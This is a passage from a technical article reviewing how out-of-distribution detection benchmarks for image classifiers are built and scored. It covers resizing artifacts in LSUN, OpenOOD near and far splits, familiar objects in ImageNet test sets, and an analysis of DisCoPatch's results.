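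A researcher who downloads the old images may not learn that anything is wrong with them. Dadalto's *Dataset Card for LSUN (r) for OOD Detection* accompanies a copy of LSUN (resize) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. In November 2025, the card recommended the images for testing OOD detection on image classifiers and had no warning about resizing. Its "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section referred readers to the original paper. The card linked two papers. The one it gave for the photographs was a scene classification paper by Limin Wang and colleagues, although Fisher Yu and colleagues built LSUN. The other was the ODIN paper, which came out three years before Tack and colleagues reported the noise. The page showed no downloads in the previous month, so few people may use this copy.

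### What the repairs left in place

Neither repair could change the CIFAR images. Torralba and colleagues did not keep the full-size web pictures, so nobody can resize them with torchvision. The two datasets in a repaired pair were still resized with different software, and a network might detect the difference. It is probably small, since Parmar and colleagues found little difference between Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters. Only a pair with both datasets from the CIFAR collection avoids the problem completely.

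The SC-OOD paper describes its resizing as "bilinear", which also leaves open whether the filter was widened to suit the amount of shrinking. This matters little for TinyImageNet pictures, which shrink by only a factor of two, but LSUN photographs are much larger. If Yang and colleagues used a library that doesn't widen its filter, their LSUN images would still contain a good deal of aliasing. Their printed examples look smoother than the old ones, but they did not publish a roughness measurement like Tack and colleagues' smoothness score.

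LSUN (FIX), by contrast, has well-documented resizing, but Tack and colleagues made it for CIFAR-10 and kept the bedrooms. Pairing it with CIFAR-100 brings back the overlap that SC-OOD removed. ImageNet (FIX) leaves out four whole classes, but its images were not checked individually, so a few may still show a dog or car in the background.

SC-OOD is also a weak test of whether a detector accepts familiar objects from a new source. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the ID side of its TinyImageNet test has 11,207 images, and a detector can reject 5% of them, or 560, at the standard threshold. A detector that accepted every CIFAR-10 image could therefore reject 46% of the moved TinyImageNet images without worsening its FPR95.

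Finally, LSUN pictures are still wide views of rooms or buildings, while a CIFAR-10 picture usually has one animal or vehicle filling most of the frame. A detector could reject an LSUN picture because of its layout, without recognising that its subject is unfamiliar. Tack and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less than the noise did. Before the repair, LSUN was between 4 and 12 points of AUROC easier than CIFAR-100 for the detectors in their table. Afterwards, the difference was at most three points, and LSUN was slightly harder for two detectors. The Gram-matrix detector is an exception. Properly resized LSUN images remained at least seven points easier for it than CIFAR-100.

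The scene photographs that Yang and colleagues moved to the ID side could help test this directly. Places365 contributed 1,305 of them for CIFAR-10. By the same calculation as for TinyImageNet, their ResNet-18 must have classified about 85% of these correctly, so the layout of a scene evidently doesn't stop the network from recognising a car or a dog in it. If a detector rejected most of these 1,305 images while accepting CIFAR-10's own, it would be responding to something other than the class.

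## Do conclusions from the early pairs hold on other data?

Most rankings of detectors from the early pairs don't hold on other data. The detectors that did best on Liang and colleagues' resized images are near the bottom of a larger benchmark. Newer detectors beat MSP by very little when the test contains new classes from the same source, though they still tend to gain more when the OOD images also look different from the training images.

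### Does one detector win on every pair?

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argued that two datasets are too few to test a detector fairly. In their three-dataset procedure, OD-test, they choose the detector's threshold and other settings using ID images and one OOD dataset, then test it on new ID images and a second OOD dataset. For example, they might find the MSP threshold that best separates CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, then apply it to new CIFAR-10 images and TinyImageNet.

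They used seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, which gave 46 pairs and 308 sets of three. LSUN and SVHN were not among them. The score was accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so chance is 50%. (The counts imply that they excluded only one combination of datasets for overlapping classes, presumably CIFAR-10 with the similar STL-10. TinyImageNet's cats and dogs therefore probably still counted as OOD for CIFAR-10.)

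An ordinary network trained to tell the ID dataset from one OOD dataset was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when a third dataset replaced the OOD images. The network had learned to recognise those two datasets, which helped little with other unfamiliar images.

ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, so it kept its early lead over MSP on these pairs, but its average accuracy was below 80%. A much simpler method, which compares an image's raw pixels with those of the most similar training images, beat MSP on average. It worked well on small greyscale pictures and approached chance on larger photographs. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the detectors was ready for use on realistic images. Their accuracies aren't comparable with the AUROCs in earlier papers, because accuracy depends on a threshold, and a threshold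 chosen on one OOD dataset can be wrong for another even when the detector ranks the images well.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors' AUROCs on 16 dataset pairs, using the same training procedure throughout and no OOD images for tuning. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The table shows the number of pairs on which the first detector beat the second.

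| Comparison | All training images | One tenth of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No detector won on every pair, hence the paper's title. Still, 14 wins out of 16 is a fairly stable lead, though the counts don't measure how large the wins were. The amount of training data mattered more. With less of it, the Mahalanobis detector went from beating ODIN on most pairs to losing on most, which Tajwar and colleagues attributed to how hard it is to estimate a covariance matrix from few images.

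They also built two artificial datasets to show that neither kind of detector is always better. In the first, the OOD points are far from both the training points and the boundary between the two classes. A classifier is most confident far from its boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector that measures distance to the nearest training point scores 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary, with a few stray training points close by. Here MSP scores 100% and the distance detector 32.5%. These points have no resizing noise or compression, so a change in ranking between pairs isn't by itself a sign of image artifacts.

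### Near and far sets in OpenOOD

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods with shared code and data. They left out LSUN (resize) and TinyImageNet (resize) because of the artifacts that Tack and colleagues had reported. They also left out Liang and colleagues' other sets but kept SVHN. They used TinyImageNet itself after removing 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR, and Places365 after removing the scene photographs that SC-OOD had identified as familiar.

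Zhang and colleagues split the OOD sets into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which both show objects, and the far group is MNIST digits, SVHN, textures and Places365 scenes. For CIFAR-100, the groups are the same except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near group. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the far sets are easier to detect because they differ from CIFAR in low-level statistics as well as meaning. As with the early pairs, a high far score could therefore come from either difference. Each near group includes the other CIFAR dataset, which comes from the same source as the ID data, but the near score averages it with TinyImageNet.

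The OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, were grouped by how well detectors performed on them, so the near sets have lower scores by definition.

The table gives average AUROC on near sets, then far sets. The CIFAR results are for ResNet-18 and the ImageNet results for ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
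| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 / 73.9 | 46.3 / 66.0 | 49.7 / 67.5 |
| Gram matrix | 58.7 / 71.7 | 51.7 / 73.4 | 61.7 / 79.7 |

The Gram-matrix and multi-layer Mahalanobis detectors performed best on the ODIN files, but here they score far below MSP, and on CIFAR-100's near sets they are close to chance. ODIN scores below MSP on the near sets in all three benchmarks.

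OpenOOD's implementation probably explains some of this collapse. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Sastry and Oore's own implementation of the Gram-matrix detector scored about 20 points higher on CIFAR-100 than the near-OOD average in the table. But it still scored below MSP on CIFAR-100, so the reversal doesn't depend on OpenOOD's code.

Other early gains also depended on the data. DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence, which they had tested only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, beat MSP by about two points on both CIFAR-10 groups but trailed it by about nine on both CIFAR-100 groups. Even SC-OOD's ranking of UDG above MCD reversed on CIFAR-10's near sets in OpenOOD, where MCD led by 91.0% to 89.9%.

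The results of newer methods also depend on the dataset. ASH, which removes a network's weaker internal responses before calculating a score, beat MSP on ImageNet-1K by two points on the near sets and more than ten on the far sets. But on CIFAR-10, it trailed MSP by about 12 points on both kinds of set. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best across all the benchmarks.

OpenOOD also has separate OOD images for choosing a detector's settings, with classes that don't appear in the test sets. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this matters by fitting a linear model to a CIFAR-100 network's features to separate ID images from OOD images. When they tested it on new images from the OOD dataset used for fitting, its average AUROC was 94.51%. When they fitted it on the other OOD datasets and held out the test dataset, its AUROC fell to 74.70%, six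 points below a score that needed no OOD images. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset. A single constant chosen on OpenOOD's designated validation set gave almost the same AUROC under the two procedures, 80.74% and 80.73%. Modest tuning on a separate dataset therefore seems safe, but a flexible model fitted to the test dataset can score far higher than it would on a dataset it wasn't fitted to. On ImageNet, the linear model also lost about seven points when the test dataset was held out, but it stayed above the unfitted score.

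### Familiar objects in ImageNet test sets

Larger photographs have more room for objects from the training classes to appear in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from any of its 1,000 classes. Some whole classes overlapped, such as "hayfield" with ImageNet's "hay". Other overlaps were accidental, such as an airplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

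The last column of the table shows the best AUROC for a detector that responds only to classes, calculated with the formula from the previous section, 1 − q/2.

| OOD set | Images with familiar objects | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3 |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8 |

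Familiar objects left in a test set can hide a real improvement. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector and 25.6 for MSP, both using the same vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. The familiar objects had penalised Mahalanobis, the better detector, more. In the early pairs, resizing noise instead exaggerated the lead of some new methods.

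The NINCO test set has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its three creators checked every image themselves and dropped any in which they saw a familiar object or weren't sure. Many of the eleven detection methods they tested still failed to beat MSP consistently. This agrees with the near-OOD results in OpenOOD, which includes NINCO, and shows that leftover familiar objects weren't the only reason MSP did well.

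NINCO doesn't control for the source of the images. Most of its classes come from iNaturalist, a site where people post photographs of wildlife, and others come from Flickr or from collections of food and household objects. A detector could still respond to the cameras or compression typical of those sources.

### New classes from ImageNet's own source

ImageNet-OOD comes closer to the same-source CIFAR pairs, on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues built it to keep covariate shift small, using images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. They removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of an ImageNet-1K class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They also removed all living things because their categories overlap in confusing ways. After about 26 hours of checking by hand, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

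They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns of scores in the table use ordinary ImageNet-1K images as ID data, and the third uses sketches of ImageNet-1K's classes. On the semantic view, a detector has to accept these sketches as ID. All scores are average AUROCs.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, sketches as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
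| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |

(Max-Logit uses the largest logit as its score, and ViM combines the logits with the network's internal features.)

ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another collection. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH did slightly worse than MSP, and the best of the nine detectors gained less than one point over MSP. ODIN's gains had also shrunk on held-out CIFAR classes. In both cases, part of the reason may be that the new classes resemble the familiar ones more closely.

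The newer detectors respond strongly to a change of style, as the results on sketches show. ViM's AUROC of 31.8% means that it usually rated a sketch of a familiar object as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. MSP did the same slightly more than half the time.

Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about any class, so a detector should score close to 50%. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs as OOD and accept noisy ones as ID. Blur and noise can therefore change these scores without any learned knowledge of objects. The experiment is more direct evidence of this than a high score on LSUN (resize).

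Max-Logit's small lead over MSP came from ranking misclassified ImageNet-1K images higher, not from recognising new classes better. Both methods gave the ImageNet-OOD images nearly the same ranks. Ranking misclassified images higher helps if the only goal is to accept familiar classes, but it makes the classifier's mistakes harder to catch, and MSP led on that task by 86.9% to 84.1%.

These results don't cover new animals or plants, which a wildlife classifier would need to detect. They also come only from convolutional networks, so they may not apply to vision transformers trained on much more data.

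### What does DisCoPatch detect?

One recent result seems to contradict the finding that new classes are hard to detect. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) reported an average AUROC of 95.0% on OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet-1K, compared with 76.0% for MSP with ResNet-50. Its 25-megabyte model trains on ImageNet-1K photographs without class labels.

During training, one network compresses and reconstructs patches of photographs. It also generates new patches from random numbers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real patches from reconstructed and generated ones. The reconstructions usually lack fine detail, and the generated patches often have the wrong kind, so the discriminator learns what fine detail in an ImageNet photograph normally looks like. Only the discriminator is needed at test time.

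To score a photograph, Caetano and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 64 × 64 pixels from a 256 × 256 version. The discriminator processes them together and adjusts its internal values using batch normalization:

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is a value inside the network, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation across the patches, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Most networks use a fixed μ and σ from training on new images. DisCoPatch calculates them from the photograph's own patches, so the result depends on the statistics of those patches. The final score is the average over all 64 patches.

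The table compares it with two of the strongest detectors in the paper. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95. Caetano and colleagues count the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C as OOD.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoPatch | 95.8 / 19.8 | 94.3 / 39.0 | 94.4 / 29.7 | 97.2 / 10.6 |
| RankFeat | 89.4 / 47.9 | 90.0 / 39.3 | 92.4 / 33.3 | 91.3 / 38.7 |
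| NNGuide, RegNet | 84.7 / 54.7 | 93.7 / 28.9 | 97.7 / 10.8 | 78.5 / 61.6 |

DisCoPatch had a large lead on SSB-hard, but on NINCO its AUROC was less than one point above NNGuide's and its FPR95 was worse. All the other detectors in the paper did worse on SSB-hard than on NINCO, while DisCoPatch did slightly better. It even did better on SSB-hard than on OpenImage-O, which belongs to the far group.

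The familiar objects in SSB-hard make this result stranger. If 41.6% of its images show familiar classes, a detector that responds only to classes can't exceed an AUROC of 79.2%. If DisCoPatch ranked all the truly unfamiliar images below every ImageNet-1K image, they would contribute 58.4 points to its AUROC, and the images with familiar objects would have to supply the other 37.4. Its AUROC on the familiar objects alone would then be 37.4/41.6, or about 90%, and higher if it made any mistakes on the unfamiliar images. So DisCoPatch must separate SSB-hard's photographs of familiar objects from ImageNet-1K's very well.

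The share comes from a sample of 400 images, but an error of five percentage points would barely change this conclusion. RankFeat and NNGuide also exceed the limit, though by less. One benign explanation is that many of the familiar objects are small or in the background, so the images still look unusual as a whole.

Low-level cues are a more likely explanation for most of the gap. DisCoPatch has no labels identifying the familiar objects, and each patch covers only a sixteenth of the image. Its training rewards sensitivity to fine detail, and it is very good at detecting damaged photographs of familiar classes. SSB-hard's images come from a processed version of ImageNet-21K. If that processing included resizing or recompression, or if the original photographs were typically a different size from those in ImageNet-1K, patches from the two datasets could differ in sharpness or JPEG traces.

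The published scores don't prove this. Patches also contain surfaces such as fur, metal and leaves, and new classes may have different textures from old ones. These differences could account for much of the result on NINCO, which has no familiar objects and so no such limit on its AUROC. Caetano and colleagues also set out to detect covariate shift, so on the distributional view a response to image processing would be a success. It would be a problem only if someone read the 95.0% as a measure of how well the model recognises new classes.

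Researchers could test the explanation with ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs of ImageNet-1K's classes, which is already part of OpenOOD. If DisCoPatch rejected many of these photographs, it would be responding to something other than new classes. Researchers could also put ImageNet-1K's test photographs through the same processing as SSB-hard, or calculate Tack and colleagues' smoothness score on both sets. If the smoothness score separated the two sets well, SSB-hard would have the same kind of fault as LSUN (resize).
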